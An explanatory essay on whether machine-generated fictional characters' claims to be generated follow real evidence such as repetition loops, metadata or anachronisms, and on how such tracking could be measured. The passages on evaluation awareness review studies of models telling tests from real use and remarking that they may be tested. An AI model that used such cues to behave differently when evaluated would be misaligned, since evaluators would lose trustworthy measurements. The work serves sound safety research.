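# Testing whether a fictional character's awareness of being machine-generated follows real evidence

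## What happens when a generated character says it is being generated?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. When people use these models to write fiction, a character occasionally announces that the world is a simulation or that a machine is writing the story. The character is right in one sense, because a machine is writing the story. But human authors have long given their characters similar lines, and models learn from human writing. The character's statements may therefore depend on real signs of machine generation, or they may only follow the habits of metafiction, which is fiction that draws attention to being fiction.

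An awareness claim is a character's statement that someone or something wrote, simulated or generated the character or its world. A character is any speaker or figure in generated text, such as the heroine of a novel or one voice in a dialogue.

### How a model produces text

A language model reads and produces text in tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, called the context, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities form the conditional distribution P(next token | context). *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) describes how software generates text from this distribution. The software samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to the probabilities, then adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. Because every token is sampled, one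 opening can lead to many different stories, which the paper represents as branches of a tree. An ordinary run follows a single path through the tree, but with the right interface a user can go back and try another.

Temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, three candidate tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 keep those values. At 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Near zero, the software picks the most likely token every time. *the compleat cybornaut*, a 2023 guide to creative work with these models, recommends values between 0.5 and a little over 1. Its users reported that output above 1.5 is gibberish for most purposes. Low settings may cause repetition.

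The software applies the temperature after the model has computed its probabilities, so the model never receives the number as input unless somebody types it into the prompt. The setting can still influence the model through its effect on the tokens already in the context.

The context window is the limited span of text that the model can take into account at once. The opening of a long story eventually falls outside it and can no longer directly affect the next token. According to the same guide, models up to GPT-3 (the language model OpenAI released in 2020) make no explicit distinction inside the window between words a person typed and words the model produced. But the two tend to differ in tone. Small departures from the style of the prompt enter the context, influence what follows and grow, which the guide describes as an accumulation of "weirdness". Generated fiction can therefore carry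 traces of how it was produced, and the model can use those traces when it computes the next line of dialogue.

Developers train a base model only to predict text, usually on a large part of the public internet. They then train it further, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, to get a post-trained model that acts as an assistant. *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, a 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows how much this changes the output. It reports what a pseudonymous researcher called Janus learned from long sessions with GPT-3. Asked for a random number, an older version of GPT-3 gave varied answers. At the same temperature, InstructGPT, the version trained on human feedback, answered 63 almost every time and usually 66 otherwise. Rewording the request changed the most common answer. The further training had narrowed the model's answers much as a lower temperature would, so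 readers cannot reliably infer the temperature from a text unless they also know which model wrote it.

### The character is not the model

Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an actor and the character to a part, but they think the comparison misleads in one respect, because an actor has usually studied a single part beforehand and a language model has not settled on one. They prefer terms taken from Janus. The simulator is the base model together with the sampling loop and the interface, and the simulacra are the characters that appear when it runs. On this account, the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, but a simulacrum can appear to have both, to the extent that the text portrays them convincingly.

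They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person answering the questions thinks of an object and keeps it in mind. A chatbot built on a language model doesn't settle on an object when told to think of one, unless it has somewhere to write it down. Instead, it generates each answer to fit the earlier ones. If the guesser gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names one that fits its answers. If the guesser regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well.

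In generated fiction, a character can report a past inner life that the earlier text never contained. A governess might declare on page ten that she has suspected for weeks that none of this is real, even if nothing on page three hinted at it. If page ten were regenerated, she might suspect nothing. Conversely, a model trained on hundreds of papers about language models can write a governess who has never heard of a computer. If the story is to stay in period, she shouldn't mention tokens, whatever the text around her looks like, so her silence would be weak evidence about what the model has picked up from its context.

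The 2023 post *Situational awareness in Large Language Models* asked how far such systems understand their own situation. It argued that the question is ill-posed until one specifies whether it concerns the simulator or one particular simulacrum. It also asked how much evidence a model "just saying something" provides, and concluded that conversation was a reasonable place to start with systems not yet capable of deception. That conclusion is harder to accept for fictional characters, because fiction often requires them to say false things convincingly.

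The model and the character may not be cleanly separate. Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, and warned that further training might blur the line between simulator and simulacra. Since then, *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) has reported that post-trained models recognise and react to their own generations. Philosophers also disagree about what the characters are. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends a realist view, on which the characters that models play in conversation at least plausibly exist as entities with minds. The paper distinguishes these from fictional characters such as Frodo Baggins. An experiment on what a character's statements depend on can be run without settling that dispute, since it needs only the text and the conditions under which the software produced it.

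### The GPT-3 stories of 2022

Janus found that, with suitable prompts, GPT-3 would write stories whose characters gradually came to suspect that some kind of fiction engine was writing them. Janus said this happened most often after GPT-3 made a mistake. *Janus' GPT Wrangling* gives the example of a story set in the Victorian era in which a character takes out her cell phone.

The model cannot remove the phone from the context, so the next tokens have to continue a text that has both a Victorian setting and a mobile phone. Human writings that combine the two are likely to be dream sequences, fantasies, or science fiction about a simulated world. Continuations of that kind therefore become more probable, and the characters start to talk about the inconsistencies around them and wonder whether they are dreaming or simulated. Once one of them says so aloud, the remark is in the context too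 and makes more such talk likely. The essay describes each step as predictable and "non-spooky", even though the outcome is odd.

This is thin evidence. The essay reports Janus's impression that errors tend to come first, but it doesn't count how many stories went this way with errors and how many did without them. Its showpiece is a long continuation of a Harry Potter fan novel in which a professor explains a magic that somewhat resembles text generation. Janus produced it by choosing among many alternative continuations, and the essay calls it a "rigged demo".

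In the essay's other case, GPT-3 tended to get stuck repeating one sentence. Its training text included online discussions of GPT-2, its 2019 predecessor, and many of the endless repetitions in that text were examples of GPT-2's output. So GPT-3 sometimes followed a loop with a sentence identifying the preceding text as an example of language model output. The essay prints one such output, from an attempt by Janus to have GPT-3 write documentation for Loom, a tool that displays a model's alternative continuations as a branching tree. The text turns into a column of the word "and", followed by the sentence "This essay discusses how to use GPT-2, a large probability language model."

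No character speaks that line, so it is only loosely an awareness claim. It also names the wrong model. Still, it links a real symptom of machine generation to a roughly correct label, and the essay cites it as a case where GPT-3 "genuinely gets it right".

### The 2023 notes on code-davinci-002

A year later Kanad Chakrabarti, a participant in the research programme AI Safety Camp, tried to bring about such moments on purpose. *Situational awareness example* (2023) is a set of rough notes from sessions with code-davinci-002, a base model that OpenAI had made available to researchers, with some help from GPT-4. Awareness claims came up easily by accident but were not always easy to produce deliberately.

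The notes list the prompts that worked. Explicitly mentioning simulation, or a film such as *The Matrix*, worked trivially. Characters from fairly obscure science fiction worked with little trouble: Trurl and Klapaucius, the robot inventors in Stanislaw Lem's stories, or Blueshell and Greenstalk, from a novel by Vernor Vinge. The notes also repeat Janus's suggestion about inconsistencies in the narrative, with a link to the Victorian phone, but they report no trial of it, so they don't independently confirm the 2022 pattern.

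The prompt for the Trurl sessions begins with Trurl declaring that he and Klapaucius "are actually simulated", and Klapaucius asking what follows from this. Chakrabarti wanted to see whether characters who already accepted the idea would act on it. In earlier sessions, characters had mentioned being in a simulation and then dropped the subject without seeming "committed" to it, which the notes call the "so what?" problem. In one continuation of the new prompt, the pair resolved to turn on the simulation, at the risk of destroying everything they knew. In another, they proposed to reverse-engineer it and find a way out. A third turned to mock physics, which Chakrabarti judged to be largely nonsense and probably an echo of Lem. When Chakrabarti passed some of the material to GPT-4, the plans became tidier, but most were generic proposals about paradoxes, other dimensions and messages to the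 creators.

The Blueshell sessions are more informative, because the prompt doesn't mention simulation. In it, Blueshell asks Greenstalk about a lawsuit that beings of the future have brought against the designers of the AI that ended life on Earth. Chakrabarti sampled at temperatures between 0.75 and 1.35, mostly below 0.95, and continued whichever branches seemed interesting or well written. About six levels into the tree, simulation came up in one or two branches, and from then on Chakrabarti tended to focus on those. In one, the characters mostly argue over whether they are simulated. In another, the defendants argue that a victory for the plaintiffs would end the simulation and everyone in it. Chakrabarti suspected the model had memorised this idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom or from fiction.

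Chakrabarti writes in the notes that calling the sessions experiments "conveys an unreasonable confidence in their rigour or reproducibility", and describes the observations as "weak hunches". Chakrabarti also offers a mundane explanation for why conversations between generated characters drift toward simulated worlds, which is that the training text is full of the subject, thanks to films, novels and Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation.

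### Two explanations for the same words

That deflationary explanation is the convention reading. The context resembles stories in which somebody discovers that the world is unreal, so the model continues it as such stories continue. This reading predicts that awareness claims will depend on genre, and not on whether a person or a machine wrote the preceding page. On the evidence reading, the claim becomes more likely because the context contains features that are more common in machine text than in human text, or a true report of how the software is producing the passage. Neither reading requires that anyone inside the story is conscious. Both describe next-token prediction, so saying that the model is only predicting the next token does not decide between them. They differ on which features of the context affect the prediction.

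The Victorian phone fits either explanation. An anachronism is a standard way to begin a story about a false world, whether a human or a machine writes it. But the phone is also some evidence that a machine wrote the page, because GPT-3 made such mistakes and human novelists seldom do. The two explanations are especially hard to separate in fiction because, as *the compleat cybornaut* points out, a model continuing a story can treat an oddity as the author's deliberate choice, and a real error then serves as a plot device.

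The passage with the repetition loop might have mentioned GPT-2 even without the loop, because it was documentation for a language-model tool, had already mentioned an AI, and presented the repeated word as a computer's output. This weakens the loop's apparent advantage as support for the evidence reading, which is that no familiar literary convention ends a column of "and" with a remark about GPT-2.

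*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that one instruction-tuned model (a post-trained model in this report's terms) produced three incompatible descriptions of itself depending on how the request was framed: a denial of consciousness in the role of assistant, an account of a human day in response to another request, and, when asked for the diary of a fictional AI, entries that described an AI's day about half the time and a human's day the rest. The paper argues that if the genre of diaries explains the diary entries, the genre of assistant transcripts must also explain the denial. This is good support for the convention reading as an account of where such statements usually come from. Evidence could still have an effect, because a statement can depend on both framing and signs of generation.

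In one of the 2023 branches, Blueshell tells Greenstalk, "You are a character in a story that the AI is writing right now." The line is literally true, but the story had already led towards it. The prompt had introduced a murderous AI, the dialogue had developed it into a jailer that keeps humanity in a simulation, and Blueshell cites an oracle at Delphi as the authority for all this. Nothing in the exchange refers to any feature of the text that a machine would be more likely to produce than a person. The transcript cannot rule out that such a feature made the line more probable anyway, because it records only what Blueshell said in this context, not what Blueshell would have said if the story had not already involved an AI and a simulation.

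The ending of the branch about the defendants points in the other direction. After the characters agree that they live in a simulation, the dialogue decays into a loop. They repeatedly tell each other, in nearly the same words, that humans need money to survive and do or do not need it to be happy. Neither character remarks on this repetition, although it is one of the plainest traces of machine generation.

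## What would show that the claim follows the evidence?

A single transcript like Blueshell's cannot show whether signs of machine generation affected what the character said. To find out, a researcher needs many continuations with those signs and many without them.

A genuine cue is a feature of the kind that matters on the evidence reading: one more typical of machine text than of human text, or a true report of the generation. A genre cue invites characters to break the fourth wall as a literary convention and carries no information about who or what produced the text. Tracking is the dependence of awareness claims, and of their content, on genuine cues when the genre cues stay the same. For a claim that a character either makes or doesn't make, it is a difference between two probabilities:

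tracking = P(claim | genuine cue present, genre cues fixed) − P(claim | genuine cue absent, same genre cues)

Suppose a researcher generates 200 continuations of a country-house mystery with a genuine cue on its last page, and 200 without the cue. If characters claim to be generated in 60 of the continuations with the cue and 20 of those without it, tracking for this story is 30% minus 10%, or 20 percentage points. If they make the claim in 180 continuations of each set, tracking is zero, even though the claim appears in 90% of the continuations. A cue can also change what the claims are about without changing their total number, for example if characters blame a machine instead of a dream.

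### Why a true claim is not enough

A governess in a machine-generated story who says on every page that a machine is writing her is right every time, even if nothing on the page suggests it. Counting her true statements therefore only measures how often she makes the claim.

A researcher can have the same model continue two sets of openings, one by human authors and one by a language model, matched for genre, period and subject. The model writes the new pages in both cases, so a character's claim to be machine-generated is true in both, and a character who always makes it adds equally to both counts. Any systematic difference has to come from the openings, but not necessarily from their authorship. If the model-written openings contain more dreams and mirrors, the difference may be a genre effect, and if the human-written ones are famous, the model may recognise the book. A researcher can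 also look for the narrower claim that a machine wrote the *earlier* pages. This is true only after the model-written openings, so it can be marked right or wrong.

The other way is to score the character's claims about run-specific facts, which are facts about the present generation that general knowledge of language models cannot supply, such as the temperature or the amount of context remaining. If the researcher sets the temperature to 0.5 or 1.5 by coin toss, a character who always complains that the words are coming too wildly will be right about half the time. The character can do reliably better only if the complaint varies with the setting.

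This only works if the fact leaves some trace that the model can use. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, attach a similar condition to their definition of situational awareness. A situationally aware model, as they define it, can recognise whether it is in training, testing or deployment, but only if those stages can be told apart. If the sampling temperature had no visible effect on the story, a character's failure to report it would likewise not be evidence either way.

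### How much a cue is worth

The strength of a cue depends on how much its frequency differs between machine text and human text. The likelihood ratio is the cue's frequency in machine text divided by its frequency in human text. Under Bayes' rule, a reader's new odds that a machine wrote the passage are the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

As an invented example, suppose that 5% of machine-written passages contain a repetition loop, compared with 0.1% of human-written ones, so the likelihood ratio is 50. Suppose also that, before looking for loops, a reader gives a passage a 1% chance of being machine-written, which is odds of 1 to 99. Finding a loop changes the odds to 50 to 99, or a probability of about 34%. Counting gives the same result. Among 100,000 passages, machines wrote 1,000, of which 50 have loops, and people wrote 99,000, of which 99 have loops. Machines therefore wrote 50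 of the 149 passages with loops.

If a reader starts with a 1% probability that a machine wrote the passage, a cue that is fifty times as common in machine text still leaves them thinking that a person probably wrote it. A reader who started at 20% would end at about 93%. The absence of a loop is very weak evidence that a person wrote the passage, since 95% of the machine passages have none either. If a cue is equally common in both kinds of text, its ratio is 1 and the first reader stays at 1%, even if it seems eerie.

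If the claim follows the evidence, then other things being equal, awareness claims should become much more frequent after a cue with a ratio of 50, a little more frequent after one with a ratio of 2, and no more frequent after one with a ratio of 1. The order of these increases matters more than their exact size, because there can be good narrative reasons for a character to stay quiet.

### Tests of whether models know they are being evaluated

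Researchers already score a related ability, called evaluation awareness, by checking a language model's answers about whether a transcript comes from a test or real use against known labels. This ability matters because developers test models before releasing them, and a test loses much of its value if the model can recognise it and behave differently. A machine-generated character is generated in every transcript, but only some transcripts are tests, so a model gains nothing by always answering "test".

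Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models distinguish tests from real use in 2025. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), they used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models five differently worded questions about whether a transcript came from an evaluation. The main score was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of an AI agent using tools to carry out a task.

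*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) cites a human figure of about 0.92, somewhat better than the 0.83. For the chat transcripts alone, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists 0.819 for human annotators, 0.789 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.760 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Li and colleagues built a benchmark from 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, and twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on it. They chose the AUROC as the score because a question that mentions evaluation may itself push a model towards answering "test". If the push is equal for both kinds of transcript, their ranking and the score stay the same. They concede that this protection is partial, since the question might push harder on ambiguous transcripts than on obvious ones. The AUROC also doesn't show how often a model mistakes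 a real transcript for a test. In a side experiment, six models labelled real conversations, mostly coding sessions, as tests about half the time.

A hint can increase both correct detections and false alarms. Nayan and colleagues began both test and real prompts with a sentence saying that the assistant was undergoing testing in a simulated conversation. The share of tests that Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B recognised rose by 47 percentage points, but the share of real prompts it mistook for tests rose by 51.5 points, and its overall accuracy fell slightly. Counting only the tests would have suggested a large gain in awareness. Mentioning *The Matrix* in a story could likewise make a character conclude more often that it is machine-generated, both when the evidence supports that and when it doesn't.

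#### Format mistaken for purpose

Many test questions are multiple choice, while real users write loosely, so a model may be recognising the layout of an exam rather than its purpose. Devbunova separated purpose from format by collecting prompts for all four combinations. She used test questions in exam format, test material in conversational form (the opening turns of a dialogue-reasoning benchmark), real user prompts in conversational form, and real user prompts that another model had rewritten in exam format. A test of characters needs to separate genuine cues from genre cues in much the same way.

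She trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rather than asking the model anything. The table gives the share of prompts that the probe labelled as tests.

| Training of the probe | Tests, exam format | Tests, conversational | Real prompts, conversational | Real prompts, exam format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast: exam-format tests against conversational real prompts | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
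| All four groups, with purpose and format crossed | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The probe looks almost perfect on the usual contrast, but the 94.5% shows that it had learned the format. When Devbunova rewrote real prompts in an academic tone without changing their structure, the probe labelled almost none of them as tests, so it was responding to rigid templates rather than formal language. The second row is weaker evidence than the first because Devbunova trained and tested that probe on different prompts from the same few sources, and it could have succeeded partly by recognising the sources.

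Nayan and colleagues gave the crossed prompts to open models and scored the models' own answers. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on the chat transcripts but 0.508 on the crossed prompts, close to guessing. The best of 32 results was 0.622, from a model with one billion parameters whose accuracy at the standard cut-off was 42%. This is weak evidence that even that model could tell purpose from format.

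The result can also depend on which model wrote the transcripts. Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations that each of the six had generated. All six judges found those of Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use, mainly because of the style of its replies. When the researchers discarded the replies and had the judges answer the same requests themselves, the requests from the Opus conversations came out as the most test-like. In fiction, a difference between human-written openings and one model's openings may therefore reflect that model's mannerisms, and might not reappear with another model.

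Matching the material more closely can remove most of the signal. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) reran tasks from their own staff's real coding sessions in a simulated environment, then showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was the evaluation. The best model chose correctly 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and most did worse than guessing. When the simulated sessions instead offered chances to sabotage safety research, all the models they compared could pick them out, so it was apparently mostly the task that gave a test away.

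In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) kept the beginning of a real conversation and had a new model write the next reply, a design that resembles continuing a human-written opening. Measured evaluation awareness was close to its level in real use and far below its level in traditional tests, as one would expect if the model mostly relies on cues in the preceding text.

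#### Remarks that nobody asked for

Answering a direct question is easier for a model than having a character bring up the subject. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously.

Spontaneous remarks are harder to score. In a well-known case from early 2024, Claude 3 Opus found a sentence about pizza toppings among hundreds of pages of essays and added to its answer that somebody might have inserted it as a joke or a test. In *AI pulls back the curtain*, Nadeau asks whether models make such remarks just as often about real inputs. He thinks not, but calls the evidence inconclusive. The most direct study he found compared requests labelled "real" with requests labelled "hypothetical", but both sets were artificial, so it gave no false-positive rate for real use. Nadeau also argues that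 some false positives don't make the behaviour less impressive. That is fair as long as models make these remarks less often about real inputs than about artificial ones, because if the rates are equal, the remarks carry no information about the input.

Mentioning tests more often doesn't indicate that a model is better at detecting them. In sabotage tests by Souly and colleagues, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases when it answered without reasoning first, compared with 26.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet Opus was slightly more accurate when the researchers asked both models to tell tests from real use.

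### Three levels of success

A character whose claims follow real cues might still understand very little. It therefore helps to separate three levels of success: responding to a cue, drawing the right conclusion from it, and knowing something that an outside reader of the same text could not know.

Responding to a cue requires only that the character's statements change when the cue does. For example, a governess might hear the vicar repeat one sentence forty times and decide that the house is haunted. If she reliably does this after repetition loops and not otherwise, the model is responding to the cue, but her explanation is wrong.

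To draw the right conclusion, she has to connect the repetition with a machine that writes text, and that machine with her own page. Berglund and colleagues call the second connection self-locating knowledge. They imagine Brad Pitt with amnesia, reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medicine. He knows the fact, but he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. A character could likewise lecture expertly on language models without applying any of it to the story she is in.

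Models can draw different conclusions from the same cue, and sensible reasoning about it can still lead to a false one. Li and colleagues print three models' comments on a benchmark's spreadsheet task that included the notice "We will also grade your final message." Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the notice as a clear sign of a test. GPT-5.4 also mentioned it, but reasoned that real work gets reviewed too, and wrongly classified the task as practical.

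Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, tried to measure how often models go beyond surface cues. They asked six small models to label prompts as tests or real use and explain why, then had a larger model sort the explanations. In models with fewer than five billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details. Near 12 billion parameters, about 60% did, and about 35% involved remembering a benchmark or working out the prompt's purpose. The paper acknowledges that a stated reason may not be the real one. A second method, which estimates how much each token contributed to the answer, gave consistent results. The top 5% of tokens supplied about 70% of the signal in a small Phi-3 model and about 45% in a larger one.

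A much stricter standard requires the character to know more than an outside reader could infer from the text. To test this, a researcher gives the same text, including any hidden instructions, to people or a different model and asks them for the same fact. If they guess the temperature as accurately as the character reports it, the character hasn't met the standard. The evaluation benchmarks give no evidence that models meet it, since human annotators matched or beat them using only the transcripts.

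The outside reader has to be a different system, because a second copy of the same model would compute the same probabilities from the same tokens, whether it had produced them or somebody had typed them in. A different system lacks those probabilities, including the ones for words the model could have drawn but didn't. If a character reported facts that depend on these probabilities more accurately than any outside reader could infer them, that would be evidence of access to the model's own processing, although researchers disagree about whether to call this introspection.

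## Which cues are real evidence and which belong to the genre?

To measure whether a character's awareness tracks real evidence, a researcher has to add a genuine cue to a story without also making the story feel more like metafiction. How hard this is depends mostly on how the cue gets into the text.

Metadata is information about the text, such as a model name or a temperature setting. Somebody has to put it into the context, and that person can lie or make a mistake. An artifact, such as a repetition loop, is a by-product of the generation itself, not a statement that could be true or false. It can still mislead a reader, because people repeat themselves too.

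*Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents in simulated environments, uses a similar distinction in its coding scheme for the agents' remarks. Some agents noticed that the clock moved only when they used a tool, which is a real consequence of how the environment runs. Others suspected that the scenario's builder had faked a particular timestamp, which concerns what somebody wrote.

### Metadata

People often write about language models, so a model's name is evidence about a passage only where the text presents that model as its source. Even then, it is poor evidence of which model wrote the passage. *STEMMA* (2026) used prompts designed to make models misidentify themselves. When a model claimed to come from another developer, it usually named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A narrator who claims to be Claude may therefore have been written by another company's model.

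Researchers usually reach commercial models through an API, an interface that lets their own program send text to the model and receive the reply. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the request names the model and may set a temperature between 0 and 2, although some newer models don't support every setting. The reply comes with a record of the model's name, the role label "assistant", the reason the generation stopped and the number of tokens used. OpenAI's sample record doesn't include the temperature.

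The stopping reason and the final token count don't exist until generation ends, so the model can't have read them while writing. A complete record pasted above a story can only be accurate about an earlier output. An accurate note about the upcoming story can include only facts the researcher fixes in advance, such as the model, the temperature and the maximum length.

The role label "assistant" shows that the text is laid out as a conversation with a model, but not that a model wrote the words under it. The researcher's program sends the whole conversation with each request, including the assistant's earlier messages, and can put any words in those messages.

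Token budgets are an unusual case because Anthropic gives some models the real figures. According to its *Context windows*, the API puts the size of the context window in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, for Claude Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. After each tool call it adds an update, such as 35,000 of 200,000 tokens used and 165,000 remaining. These figures are true and specific to the run. A story written in one go involves no tool calls, so the model would receive only the total. Other models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 as well as Opus 4.7 and its successors, don't receive these messages.

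If a researcher gives Claude Sonnet 5 a story with no metadata as a control, the context still contains a true statement about the model's token budget, and chat formats add hidden tags. These additions can spoil the control. A base model continuing plain text avoids both problems.

The researcher may also be wrong about which model is running. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models by their one-word answers to simple questions, and with forty answers it picks the right model from 94 candidates 92.5% of the time. It checked 96 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer their models. Of these, 92 matched the advertised model, one served a different model, one was consistent with a different reasoning configuration, and two remained unresolved. The number of tokens billed can also reveal text that a provider has added to the prompt. Running an open model on one's own computer removes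 most of this doubt.

### Artifacts

A repetition loop often indicates that the text was sampled with little randomness. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) had models continue human texts in English and Czech. At temperature 0, some models repeated a single Czech sentence or paragraph indefinitely, so the researchers had to exclude them at that setting.

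But settings other than temperature also affect how visible such traces are. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) asked trained annotators to mark errors in news paragraphs without telling them whether a person or a machine had written each one. When GPT-3 always chose the most likely token, the annotators marked more errors in its paragraphs than in those of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. Adding a frequency penalty, which lowers a token's score each time the token appears, reduced GPT-3's errors to about the human level. Repetition can also be less obvious in longer texts. Chakrabarti says in *Situational awareness example* that GPT-4 drifted into nearly repeating whole paragraphs rather than phrases.

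Incoherence can indicate the opposite, that the text was generated with a very random setting. *For Generated Text, Is NLI-Neutral Text the Best Text?* (2023) found that a more random setting made text more likely to contradict its prompt, and that contradictory text was more often incoherent or off topic. Human authors also write nonsense verse and delirious narrators, so incoherence is better evidence of machine generation in a sober country-house mystery than in a dream sequence.

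A cut-off ending often means the generation reached its token limit. In that case, according to OpenAI's *Chat*, the record gives "length" as the reason for stopping. Nothing follows the cut in the same run, so a character can comment on it only if someone gives the text back to the model to continue. A human text can also end mid-sentence if a researcher takes its first 500 words, as Milička and colleagues did. Unless the cut itself is the cue under test, all openings should end with a complete sentence.

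#### Contradictions and lost text

When a story contradicts itself, the earlier page is usually still in the model's context window, so a contradiction is not a reliable sign that the page has dropped out. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had models write stories from 2,000 prompts and used an automatic checker to look for contradictions. It found 0.11 errors per 10,000 words from GPT-5 with reasoning, 0.52 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.45 from MiniMax-M1-80k, all models from 2025. The Claude stories averaged about 8,900 words and that model's window holds 200,000 tokens, so the whole story was still in the window when the model contradicted it.

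Errors increased roughly in proportion to story length, so a long story has more errors but not necessarily more per page. *ConWriter* (2026) found that some models made fewer errors per word in longer stories than in shorter ones. For two Qwen models in *Lost in Stories*, the passages with errors had 12% and 19% higher entropy than the text as a whole, meaning the model spread its probability over more possible next tokens. A contradiction is therefore better evidence that the model was uncertain at that point than that it had lost track of the story's beginning.

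Early text can still drop out of the model's context window. Anthropic's API rejects a prompt that is too long for the window, but chat interfaces may remove the oldest text to make room. Suppose page one gives the butler a wooden leg, then drops out of the window, and on page ninety the butler sprints upstairs. A reader of the whole book can see the contradiction, but the model's context includes only the sprint, so the model could have a character respond to the contradiction only by luck. To make this artifact a usable cue, the researcher has to restore page one before asking for page ninety-one.

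#### Planted artifacts

A researcher can create a decoy cue by typing a loop into a story written by a person. The typed loop looks the same as a generated one, so a character would have equally good grounds for suspicion, but would be wrong to conclude that a machine wrote the page. If the researcher instead copies a loop from one of the model's own earlier runs, that conclusion is true.

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, describe a way to plant contradictions in human stories. A model picks a fact from the first act and rewrites the story with that fact reversed. Software then joins the original first act to the rewritten later acts. Human reviewers accepted 207 of about 300 results as real contradictions. The drawback for testing awareness claims is that a machine has rewritten the later acts, so a person should make the changes if the page is supposed to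 be human-written.

### Genre cues

One genre cue is an author who intrudes into the story, as in Miguel de Unamuno's novel *Niebla* (1914), where the author tells the hero that he is a fictional character. Another is a found manuscript, as in Gabriel García Márquez's *One Hundred Years of Solitude* (1967), where the last of the Buendía family deciphers a manuscript containing his family's whole history, up to the moment he is reading it. A model that has learned from such books can continue either situation without any evidence about its own output.

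The same goes for references to *The Matrix*, which worked easily in Chakrabarti's sessions, and to *World on a Wire*, Rainer Werner Fassbinder's television serial about a simulated world.

Talk of glitches is easier to confuse with real evidence. In *The Matrix*, the hero sees the same black cat twice, and his companions explain this as a glitch in the simulation. This repetition is an event in the story, described in ordinary prose, whereas in a repetition loop the prose itself repeats. A model could write a scene like the film's because it has learned the plot, so a character's report of seeing the same cat twice is not evidence that the character is responding to a loop.

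Testers need to measure whether a particular feature is a genre cue, meaning that it has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the model under test writes about glitches far more often than human authors do, the word "glitch" is weak evidence of machine authorship.

### The anachronism

An anachronism can be a model's mistake or an author's device. *Lost in Stories* gives an example, which it describes as coming from a real generated story, in which Lady Emily takes out an iPhone in nineteenth-century London to text a friend. This closely resembles the Victorian phone in Janus's account of GPT-3, so the error did not end with that model. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could write as people of particular backgrounds would have written between 1831 and 1930, and none was fully persuasive. Mark Twain, by contrast, used anachronism deliberately in his 1889 novel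 about a nineteenth-century American at King Arthur's court, and time travel has been a stock plot ever since.

Whether the characters or narrator remark on an anachronism can help somewhat in separating real evidence from genre convention. Lady Emily posts on Instagram about the lovely weather and puts the phone back in her purse while horse-drawn carriages pass, and nobody reacts. In a story about time travel or a false world, somebody would probably stare at the phone. A researcher can therefore write two versions, one in which the phone passes without comment and one in which the narrator calls it an impossible object. If awareness claims become more frequent only in the second, genre convention explains the increase. If they also become more frequent in the first, the result is still ambiguous, because even a phone that nobody remarks on resembles the beginning of a familiar plot.

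Smaller anachronisms, such as a word that came into use forty years too late, have much weaker literary associations, but modern historical novelists make the same slips. The likelihood ratio for machine generation may therefore be high when the alternative is genuine Victorian prose, but close to 1 when it is a recent novel set in that period. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that even expert readers find it relatively difficult to judge whether a passage suits its period, so their ratings wouldn't easily settle the question. It is safest to test anachronisms separately from the main comparison.

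### Four versions of one opening

Suppose the researcher runs the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at temperature 1, with a limit of 800 tokens. Every version of the story contains the same paragraph:

> Clara put her newspaper down and went to look for the others. It had rained since breakfast, and nobody had left the house. Somebody had locked the library from the inside. Her brother was standing at the door. "What do you make of this?" he asked.

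Only the line before it changes.

| Version | First line |
|---|---|
| True metadata | Note at the head of this story: text generated by the language model Llama 3.1 405B, temperature 1.0, maximum length 800 tokens. |
| Metadata naming the wrong model | Note at the head of this story: text generated by the language model Qwen 2.5 72B, temperature 1.0, maximum length 800 tokens. |
| Publisher's colophon | Note at the head of this story: text printed by the Norwich firm Marsh and Webb, first edition, demy octavo, 312 pages. |
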